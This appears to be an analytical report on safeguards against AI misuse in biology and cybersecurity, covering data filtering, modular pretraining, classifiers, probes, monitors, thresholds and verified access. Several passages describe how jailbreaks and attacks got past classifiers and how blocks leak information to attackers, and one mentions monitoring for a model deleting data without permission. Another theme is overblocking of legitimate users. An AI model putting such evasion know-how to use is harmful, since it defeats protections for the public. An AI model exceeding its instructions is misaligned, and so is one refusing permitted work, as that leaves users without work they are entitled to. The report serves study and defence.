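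Most leading developers filter their training data to some extent, according to Rathi and Radford. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned filtering had explained precisely what they removed or how much. OpenAI says it filtered GPT-5.6's training data for personal information and for harmful or sensitive content, but gives no details about biology. Sol scored more than twice as high as the average virologist on virology troubleshooting, which suggests that plenty of virology remained in the data.

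### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering the training data withholds knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with virology data and another without it, but a full training run for each type of customer would be extremely expensive.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAM, a way to get several models from one training run. Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a large block of weights that does much of the processing. GRAM adds a few much smaller blocks beside it, one for each sensitive field. When the training text is about virology, the large block and the virology block both process it. The training program always updates the virology block but updates the rest of the model only part of the time, so most of what is specific to virology ends up in the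 small block.

The layer adds up the outputs of all active blocks, so an operator can remove a field of knowledge by leaving out its block. Four small blocks allow 16 combinations. The operator could include the virology block for an approved virologist and leave it out for everyone else.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues report results as a *compute ratio*. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts text in a field as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for fields an operator keeps and 0 for those it removes. In practice it never gets near 0, because general language skill helps the model predict any text.

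GRAM nearly matched five separately filtered models while using about a fifth of the computing power for training. It did better than filtering when labels were missing. With only half of the training data labeled, the ratio for removed fields was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. A filter lets unlabeled virology into the whole model, whereas in GRAM much of it seems to end up in the block that already specializes in virology. That could matter a great deal in practice, since no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

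The technique has improved quickly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia and compared its method with the original version. The original was so inefficient that the finished model performed only about as well as a model trained on filtered data did a fifth of the way through training.

GRAM is still far from a commercial product. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted text, which is only a proxy for the models' abilities. They don't know whether post-training would blur the separation between blocks. They also tested resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge, as it would from a filtered model.

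*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a cheaper way to reach a similar goal. The method leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model but trains the model to use it only after a special marker, which the company's software inserts and users can't type. The paper acknowledges that this is risky if someone bypasses the restriction. The method would offer no protection in a model that people can download, because whoever runs the software can insert the marker.

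### What filtering can't stop

A model can use a fact it didn't learn in training if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, with the help of a Claude model, and asked them with and without a summary of the scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the summary. A model that can search the web could find such papers itself. Circuit breaking helped by making models worse at using the supplied text, but no defense or combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

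O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model with a search tool adds little if its user could have done the same search. That is partly right, but a good model can also connect papers and explain them to someone who couldn't follow them alone. Finding an answer in a summary, though, is mostly reading comprehension, so it doesn't show that a filtered model could work out why an experiment failed, which is the help OpenAI worries about most. Nobody has yet shown how well a large filtered model would troubleshoot with access to the literature, and that seems to be the most important open question about filtering.

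This weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could give everybody the filtered model and give trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

Filtering training data suits biology better than cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as using toxic language. Weapons-related biology fits the first description fairly well, but hacking doesn't, because a model learns to find flaws in software largely by learning how software works. Even if a developer deleted every article about break-ins, the model could still find a missing security check in the code for a login page. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove much of the ordinary code, which would leave the model bad at programming,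 one of the main things customers pay for.

An attacker also supplies much of the necessary information with the request, as the target's code or its responses. GRAM did separate cybersecurity from other fields, but the training text for that field was research papers. The test measured how well the model predicted more of those papers, so a model could do badly on it and still be good at hacking.

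### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an *open-weight* model gives up control of it by publishing the weights, which anyone can download, run on their own computers and train further. This lets a hospital use the model without sending patient data to another company, and lets researchers study it in ways that a closed model doesn't allow.

Most safeguards against misuse depend on the developer controlling access to the model, though. The classifiers that check requests and answers, including those that monitor the model's internal activity, run on the developer's servers, and someone who downloads the weights can leave them out. The developer then has no account to ban and can't fix a jailbreak in copies that people have already downloaded. The only remaining safeguards are those trained into the weights, which for most models are refusals that further training can remove.

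In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its tests of recent open-weight models, including hacking tasks and simulated attacks, were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused all direct harmful requests, but that jailbreaks succeeded 98 to 100% of the time.

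How much this matters depends on how capable the open models are. Estimates of their lag behind the best closed models vary with the skill and the method:

| Source | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry for Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

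Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index for its general estimate. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a cybersecurity version of that index. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open model on that version. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open one matching it.

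AISI's lower figure comes from short tasks that test single skills. Its higher figure comes from long simulated attacks, including the 32-step attack on a company network that GPT-5.6 Sol later completed in most attempts. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older, at an estimated $46 per attempt instead of $85. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. Barry's figure and AISI's come from different tests, so comparing them can't show that the gap has widened again since July. AISI also made little effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated their lag.

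AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. A safeguard on the best closed model keeps its skills from attackers only until an open model catches up, which usually takes three to seven months by these estimates. That delay helps a lot in cybersecurity, because defenders can use it to find and patch flaws. It probably helps less in biology, because a few months is little time to develop a vaccine or prepare hospitals for an outbreak. The delay isn't guaranteed, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

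Developers of open models could still limit biology assistance by filtering the training data or, if GRAM works at full size, by deleting the virology block before publishing the weights. Either safeguard would remain in the downloaded model, and an attacker would need data, expertise and computing power to reverse it. But the developer has to decide to use these safeguards before training begins, and nobody else can add them afterwards.

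Cybersecurity has no comparable option. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October 2026 in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes revealed the flaws, so filtering the training data could not have kept that information from the model.

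## Classifiers that check requests and answers

The classifiers around a model give each request or answer a score, roughly the probability that it belongs to a blocked category. The company chooses a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it.

A developer can also repair a classifier without changing the main model. By June 30, 2026, Anthropic had trained a new cybersecurity classifier in response to the Amazon researchers' report about Fable 5. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding work more often.

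### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design that Anthropic still builds on. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English for what the classifier should allow and block. For example, the rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals.

A classifier needs many thousands of training examples, far more than real attackers supply. The researchers therefore used a language model that had never been trained to refuse. It wrote requests covering every rule, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples and combined them with known jailbreaks so that the classifier would recognize the same request in different forms. They also added ordinary requests collected from contractors to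 teach it what harmless requests look like.

When the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and retrain the classifier. For its August 2026 update of Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on it, and retrained the classifier on new data.

The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the user's request before the model replied. The other checked the answer as the model wrote it, predicting after every token whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the prediction crossed the threshold, the system stopped the answer. Checking only finished answers would have been simpler, but users would have had to wait for the whole text before seeing any of it.

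Checking word by word makes false alarms more likely. A 500-token answer gives the classifier 500 chances to raise one, and a single alarm ends the answer. The researchers dealt with this by gradually changing the score they trained the classifier on:

score = (1 − ω) × current prediction + ω × highest prediction so far

ω starts at 0, so the classifier learns from each prediction separately, which keeps training stable. By three-quarters of the way through training, ω has risen to 1. From then on, only the highest prediction counts, as in real use, and the classifier learns not to raise its score until it is confident.

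Sharma and colleagues measured what each part contributed on a sample of prompts from their red-teaming. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and refusal training only reduced this to about 14%. Adding the request classifier brought it down to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well brought it down to 0.5%. (The first figure is low because many testers had reworded their questions until they were no longer really harmful.)

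The paper's best-known results come from two different versions of the system. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the prototype, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power than the model alone. It blocked over 95% of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model, but it covered only chemical weapons and human testers never attacked it directly. So by early 2025 Anthropic had shown robustness and practicality for deployment in separate versions, but not yet in the same system.

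### The 2026 redesign

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in the older design, in which the classifier that checked answers did not have access to the questions. On the cinema's website, for example, whether the answer "yes" spoils the film depends on the question. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which reads the request first and then the answer alongside it. This took about 50% more computation than the old pair, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

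They then cut the cost by putting a smaller classifier in front. It checks everything and passes anything suspicious to the large classifier, which makes the decision. The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed on about a tenth of the traffic, so the total was about 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the cost of using the large classifier on everything. Oversensitivity in the small classifier does little harm, since a false alarm only leads to a second check. But the large classifier never receives what the small one misses, so the first stage limits how much the whole system can catch.

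In the final design, a *linear probe* does this first check. As the main model processes each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

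This simple probe needed careful training. The researchers averaged its score over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word couldn't trigger an alarm. They also had to account for each training example having only one label, which covers the whole conversation. Suppose two answers about a murder mystery begin with the same plot summary, but only one goes on to name the murderer and is labeled "harmful". The shared opening is harmless, but it carries that label in one of the two examples, so ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for it toward 50%.

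The solution was to weight each position in the text by *e* raised to the power of the probe's score there. A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can give the plot summary low scores with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score when the murderer's name appears. A high score on a harmless answer brings a large penalty.

When the probe flags a conversation, the system runs a separate classifier on it and combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. The combination did much better than either alone on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, though the researchers chose the weights using the same data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. The probe seems to detect different things from a classifier that reads the text, since its outputs agreed less closely with a text classifier's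 than two text classifiers' outputs did with each other.

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious bypasses per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

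A bypass counted as serious if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

The savings are clear, but the evidence on robustness is weaker than the table suggests, because testers found so few serious bypasses. They found one in about 198,000 queries against the final design. At the old design's rate, they would have found about four on average, but there was still about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 in about 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one, which is better evidence that reading the question and answer together helps. Skilled testers outside the main program still found universal jailbreaks for the third design, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

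The refusal rate also improved less than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but in their own comparison the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic.

### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI also runs a check that uses little compute before one that uses more. Its first check classifies only the subject of a conversation, while Anthropic's probe is meant to detect harmful requests at this first stage.

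OpenAI's approach has an advantage when users hide their intentions. Someone who presents weapons work as vaccine research is still asking about viruses, so the request goes on to the second stage. The disadvantage is that a student's biology homework goes there too, which makes the second stage more expensive to run. OpenAI uses two kinds of topic classifier on the larger models, Sol and Terra. One reads the text, the other reads the model's activations, and a flag from either sends a request to the second stage. The smallest model, Luna, has only the kind that reads text.

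The second check, by the safety reasoner, assigns the content to a threat category. This is more useful than a single danger score because OpenAI's policy allows some users help in categories that are blocked for others. Verified security researchers can get some help with exploits that the system blocks for everyone else, but the most dangerous categories are blocked for them too.

The *activation classifiers*, which can pause an answer on Sol and Terra, work on much the same principle as Anthropic's probe. If the safety reasoner finds nothing wrong, the answer continues. A false alarm therefore causes only a short wait, so OpenAI can make these classifiers fairly sensitive without ruining many answers. OpenAI uses this system only for higher-risk cases.

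OpenAI has to train new activation classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models. A classifier that reads text is much easier to reuse with a new model.

OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and added another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, for example by deleting data without permission. This monitor runs alongside the model without delaying it, so OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

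Tests of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra show that classifiers can compensate when the model itself fails to refuse. The nonprofit SecureBio, which studies catastrophic biological risks, received several versions before the release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version without biology classifiers rarely refused requests on a test about evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models had refused such requests even without classifiers. Versions with the full production safeguards refused every time.

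OpenAI fixed the early version after SecureBio reported the problem. An ordinary user would never have noticed it because the classifiers masked it. Defense in depth is meant to work this way, but it also means that a test of the complete system can miss the loss of a whole layer.

### What the recall figures show

GPT-5.6's monitors had an overall recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. The test set combined borderline or plausibly dangerous conversations from real use, cases from OpenAI's investigators, and artificial examples of behavior that OpenAI hasn't seen in practice. Specialists in biology and cybersecurity checked the cases.

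A set like this is useful for comparing versions of the same monitor. If a new version catches fewer cases than the last one, the developer learns something has gone wrong before customers or attackers do. The set also gives some idea of where the monitor is weak, although the gap between the two fields could be partly because OpenAI chose harder cybersecurity cases.

The figures don't measure what share of harmful requests the monitors catch in everyday use. Everyday recall could well be higher, because the test cases are hard, but it could also be lower, because a test set can only contain kinds of misuse that somebody has noticed or imagined. If OpenAI found some of the real conversations with its older monitors, the set will underrepresent whatever those monitors tend to miss. The cases from investigators should reduce this problem but can't eliminate it.

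OpenAI also doesn't report how many cases the set contains. The 80.6% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 100 cybersecurity cases and about 2.5 points with 1,000.

An outside test gave a much lower figure. SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards on, biology requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, and Sol refused 66.2% of them. Astra later refused 82.9%. These figures count the model's own refusals as well as the monitors' blocks, so one would expect them to be higher than OpenAI's 94.8%. Part of the gap may be a disagreement between SecureBio and OpenAI about what a model should refuse. Still, the 94.8% is best read as a result for one set of cases.

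Test scores can depend heavily on the choice of cases. In the refusal tests described earlier, Sol avoided an unsafe answer to 94.3% of severe biology prompts. OpenAI later assembled another set of severe biology prompts, which automated attackers had written to get past earlier GPT models, and Sol refused 10.3% of those. Both tests measured the model without its classifiers, but the classifiers' scores can also depend on which cases are used. A fixed test set also doesn't show how well a classifier holds up against an attacker who tries something else after each failure.

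### Refusing, switching models or cutting the answer off

After a classifier flags a request or answer, the developer has to decide what the user sees. With Claude Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. At launch the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, but by August flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are again one model with different safeguards.

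For an honest user, a fallback is usually much better than a refusal. Someone who asks about a blood test gets a good answer from Opus 5 and may not mind the change. A professional virologist loses more, because the hard questions they wanted Fable 5 for are the ones that go to Opus 5. Since users still get an answer after a false alarm, Anthropic can also block more widely than it could if every false alarm led to a refusal.

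But falling back to a weaker model is only as safe as that model. Anthropic justifies it by saying that Opus 5 is less skilled in biology than Fable 5 and can't help a malicious user as much. The company upgraded the fallback model within two months of Fable 5's launch, and it will have to check this again with every upgrade. If the weaker model could also give dangerous help, its own safeguards would have to stop the request.

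Cutting an answer off midway is the most awkward outcome for the user, who is left with half an explanation and may not know what was wrong with it. The interruption is worse when the model is carrying out a task, because it may leave a program half rewritten. OpenAI warns that Astra's checks can stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

An attacker can learn from all three responses. A refusal or an announced fallback shows that the attempt failed, so the attacker can change it and try again. An interrupted answer also shows roughly which part triggered the block, and the attacker keeps the text before it. OpenAI gave its outside testers live information about the classifiers' decisions and reports that this let them look for weak points far more systematically. Ordinary users see much less, but every visible block gives them a little of the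 same information.

A developer could reveal less by switching models without telling users. This would usually do more harm than good, because honest users would get worse answers without knowing to check them or ask elsewhere.

Stopping an answer partway also depends on the software around the classifier. During the 2025 red-teaming, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had worked, but a programming error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after it flagged the answer.

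### Where classifiers fail

A classifier that reads only the conversation can't verify facts such as whether a system's owner has agreed to a security test, so Anthropic has Fable 5 block "high-risk dual use" work for everyone until the company has better ways to identify trustworthy users.

Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models would miss, while allowing it to find easier ones. This rule is hard to apply because when a user submits code, nobody yet knows what flaws it contains or how hard they are to find. The classifier has to predict this from the request, or wait until the answer begins to reveal the flaw. This may partly explain why Fable 5 also blocks many requests that Anthropic considers low-risk.

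A classifier judges a limited amount of text, so it can miss an operation that someone has split into harmless-looking steps, even when the intent would be obvious from the whole task. OpenAI now gives Astra's monitors more context for users it considers high-risk. Doing the same for everyone would cost more, and sometimes the necessary records don't exist. Astra's other monitor, which looks for unauthorized actions, can't connect certain requests from software developers into one task because those requests carry no lasting conversation identifier.

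The published tests of Anthropic's classifiers provide little evidence about this problem. Testers had to get a chatbot to answer a fixed list of questions, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to other uses. A model that works for hours on someone's computer produces far more text, much of it commands and code.

Classifiers are also less reliable on inputs unlike anything in their training data. Sharma and colleagues found that more varied training examples helped with unfamiliar attacks, and that larger classifiers performed better on unfamiliar requests. But Cunningham and colleagues later found two classes of attack that got past the older design.

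Strange inputs can confuse the main model as well as the classifiers, which gives the developer some protection. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who used either would have got past the classifiers but received noticeably worse advice, which a novice might not recognize as wrong. However, the difference between the two attacks suggests that a persistent attacker could find one that reduces accuracy less. OpenAI's automated search found a jailbreak that barely affected GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. OpenAI then changed its safeguards until that particular attack no longer worked.

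## Setting the threshold and the cost to legitimate users

Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it catch more dangerous requests but also block more harmless ones, and raising the threshold does the reverse. A better classifier can catch more dangerous requests while blocking fewer harmless ones. But even with the best classifier it can train, a developer still has to decide how many more harmless requests to block in order to catch a few more dangerous ones.

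### The safety margin

Anthropic adds a *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. Cybersecurity requests range from fixing a typo in a program to assembling a complete attack. If Anthropic put the boundary exactly where requests become dangerous, some dangerous ones would get through because the classifier's scores are imprecise. It therefore moves the boundary toward the harmless end, so that a request has to look, in Anthropic's words, "very clearly safe" to be allowed.

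The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A trick that makes a request look slightly safer may only unlock something inside the margin, which isn't very dangerous. But people can still call this a bypass, and a wide margin gives them more harmless things to unlock. Anthropic describes the Amazon researchers' June report as a case of this.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In cybersecurity, much of that margin is what the company calls low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or testing encryption protocols for research. Anthropic would prefer to allow most of this work but blocks "a large fraction" of it. It doesn't aim to block debugging or routine network administration, though the classifier sometimes blocks them.

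This makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. Anthropic's announcements use it for any harmless request that the system blocks, including those in the margin, but the Fable 5.1 system card defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". By the system card's definition, a company could eliminate its false positives by deciding to block everything. Under either definition, it could also reduce them by changing the rules on what users may do, without making the classifier more accurate.

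### Why most blocks are wrong

As a hypothetical example, suppose people have 10 million conversations with a model, and 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier with 90% recall would block 90 of the dangerous conversations. If it also blocked 1% of the harmless ones, it would block about 100,000 of those, so only about one in 1,100 blocked conversations would be dangerous.

This classifier isn't bad. It is 90 times as likely to block a dangerous conversation as a harmless one, but there are 100,000 harmless conversations for every dangerous one. In general:

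odds that a block is right = (dangerous conversations ÷ harmless conversations) × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

The ratio of correct to mistaken blocks here is 1/100,000 × (90% / 1%), or about 1 to 1,100. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would barely improve it. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 9 in a million.

| Invented classifier | Dangerous caught | Dangerous missed | Harmless blocked | Blocks that are right |
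|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 1% false positives | 90 | 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Same recall, 85% fewer false positives | 90 | 10 | 15,000 | 1 in 170 |
| 99% recall, 2% false positives | 99 | 1 | 200,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Even with the large improvement in the second row, more than 99% of blocked requests are still legitimate. No realistic filter can avoid this when harmful requests are so rare.

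The third row shows the effect of lowering the threshold. Compared with the first row, the classifier catches nine more dangerous conversations and blocks 100,000 more harmless ones, or about 11,000 for each extra dangerous conversation caught. If each of those blocks costs the user a dollar's worth of time, the stricter setting costs about $11,000 per extra dangerous conversation caught. If one dangerous conversation in a million led to a $100 billion disaster, catching one would save $100,000 on average, and the stricter setting would be well worth it. If the chance were one in 100 million, catching one would save only $1,000, and the stricter setting would cost more than it saved.

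Nobody knows that probability to within a factor of 100, and I think this is why people who agree on all the facts about a classifier can still disagree about its threshold.

### How Anthropic loosened Fable 5's filters

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. CyberScoop quoted the company's admission that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

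An average of 5% could mean that everyone loses one session in 20, or that one user in 20 loses every session. The second was probably closer to the truth, because Anthropic had blocked nearly all biology. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (The Next Web) that the overblocking had become a running joke. Users said that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. After the August update, one observer still joked that the model refused basic questions about human reproduction.

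Anthropic had expected complaints, but argued that the broad filter let it release the model for everything else weeks or months sooner than if it had waited for a better one. In August it replaced the filter with the rewritten classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the change helped patients, students and doctors much more than research biologists.

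The cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report flagged more harmless coding work than its predecessor. Then, in September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. More precisely, users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards.

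Part of that drop came from a rule change that lets everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. If "previous safeguards" means the stricter July classifier, another part may have just undone July's increase. But the classifier also seems to have become more accurate. When Anthropic tested it on sessions that a language model had judged purely defensive, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5. It still blocked more than Opus 5 because Anthropic kept a wider margin for the more capable model.

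Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards in both fields and directs professionals to recently expanded verification programs. The company's help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, lists the same restricted subjects for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. It warns of "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity and recommends against using any of the three for professional biology. Fable 5.2 therefore doesn't seem to have opened any major new subject to the public.

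### OpenAI's tenfold increase

OpenAI moved in the other direction that summer. In July, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of its previous models. It acknowledged that this could hinder harmless users, and described its approach as "starting conservatively" and improving with experience.

The figure is hard to interpret. If it refers to the same kinds of activity before and after, the older safeguards can't have caught more than 10% of it, because the new ones can't catch more than 100%. More likely, OpenAI also began blocking activity that it used to allow, which would mean a wider safety margin. "Potentially harmful" covers a lot of legitimate security work, and it's unclear from the statement how much of the increase was such work.

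Anthropic's 85% and 60% are reductions in how much its filters interfere, while OpenAI's tenfold figure is an increase in how much its filters stop. Each company's figures show only the favorable side of a trade-off, so they can't be judged without also knowing how much Anthropic's filters stop and how much OpenAI's interfere.

### What a block costs

After a fallback, the rest of the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. Switching back may not work, because the request that triggered the fallback is still in the conversation and can set off the classifier again.

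The user may not have written the text that triggers the safeguards, because Anthropic also checks files, web search results and anything else the model reads. An assistant summarizing a folder of papers could lose access to Fable because of one paper on toxicology. Businesses that build their own software on the model have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a false positive leaves them without an answer.

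Users also pay for requests that a biology classifier blocks before the model has produced anything. Anthropic charges for these to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but it doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. The company explains that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, which implies that the rate for cybersecurity is higher.

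Benchmark results give a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce programming performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, which differs only in its safeguards. Some of that gap may come from security tasks that Anthropic means to restrict, and some may be chance, but five percentage points is still a noticeable loss on a test of general programming ability.

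### The complaints and the reply

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in his first tests Fable 5 handed Opus 4.8 his routine work, including incident response, intrusion detection and basic forensics. CSO suggested that the classifiers might be flagging anything related to cybersecurity instead of separating attackers from defenders. One person's early tests can't establish that, but the categories Anthropic published in July list incident response as a benign use it doesn't intend to block. If Lee described his tasks accurately, at least some of those blocks were mistakes by Anthropic's standard.

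The blogger cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, called the company's approach to biology "a confused mixture of ungrounded rhetoric, poor execution, and fear-mongering". Anthropic was able to remove most of the biology fallbacks within two months, which gives some support to the charge of poor execution. Fear-mongering is a harder charge to sustain unless Anthropic's tests were badly wrong, because they found that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon.

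Anthropic's main reply is that false alarms are frustrating, but failing to block a request for help with a weapon could be catastrophic. The blogger thezvi was annoyed that he couldn't ask Fable about its own model card, but he defended the release in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argued that the practical alternative to getting the weaker model 5% of the time was getting it 100% of the time.

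That is a good argument for most users but not for virologists, who get the weaker model for nearly all serious work either way. It also assumes that Anthropic couldn't have built the August classifier before June. The company says that would have meant a delay, which is plausible, but outsiders can't check how long.

Anthropic's other way of helping defenders is to give them the model's results instead of direct access. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that malicious users have far less opportunity to steer the model if they can receive only an output such as a patch or a security alert. This suits a company that wants its code repaired but is less useful to an investigator like Lee, who needs to ask follow-up questions about an intrusion.

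Anthropic is also starting to consider who is asking, and says it uses "account trust signals" on its Opus models to reduce false positives. In the invented example, suppose 90 of the 100 dangerous conversations came from newer accounts that produced only 1 million of the 10 million conversations. Applying the original classifier to those accounts alone would catch 81 dangerous conversations and block about 10,000 harmless ones, a tenth as many as before. The gain would shrink once attackers learned to use older accounts.

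### Did more harm get through?

The most important missing figure is how many dangerous requests the looser filters let through. For the August biology update, Anthropic says only that it verified the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, which could mean 99% of the time or 80%.

The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the classifier still catches as many dangerous conversations, because nearly all fallbacks are false alarms. In the example, total blocks fall from about 100,090 to 15,090 if recall stays at 90%, and to 15,050 if recall drops to 50%. Both reductions round to 85%, but the classifier misses five times as many dangerous conversations at 50% recall as at 90%.

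Anthropic has published more about cybersecurity. According to the system card, Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" a test of whether they flag harmful requests, reaching the top of its scale. This suggests that they have no obvious failures, but it doesn't show how well they handle harder cases. The test also uses the current rules to decide which requests are harmful. Those rules now allow people to use Fable 5.1 to find flaws in open-source code, so the classifiers' recall doesn't fall when they let an attacker do this.

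Measuring how much harm the classifiers miss in real use is difficult, even for Anthropic. If 10 dangerous conversations remained among 9.9 million permitted ones, reviewers would have to read about a million to find one. Checking whether a particular update made things worse would take much less work. Anthropic could run the old and new classifiers on the same past conversations and review only those that the old one blocked and the new one allowed. In the example there would be about 85,000 of these, few enough for an automated grader to sort through before experts read the most worrying ones. The comparison wouldn't show how attackers adapt to the new classifier, but it would help estimate how many dangerous conversations the new one allows that the old one blocked.

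## Verified users, account monitoring and repair

Classifiers judge what a user asks, but a developer can be less strict if it also knows who is asking. For example, a request to break through a bank's login page is alarming from a stranger but routine from the bank's own security team. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore vet some users and relax selected safeguards for them, which is known as trusted access. They also monitor how the accounts of both vetted and unvetted users behave over time.

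### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in the classifiers Anthropic applies to them. Anthropic says the two perform "effectively the same" in sessions where no classifier is triggered.

Because the classifiers are separate, Anthropic can turn off the safeguards in one field for a customer and keep them on in another. It planned to give biology researchers the same model with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on, the opposite of what its security partners get. The weakness is that the model behind the classifiers still has all of its skills, so anyone who gets hold of an approved account can use the skills that account unlocks.

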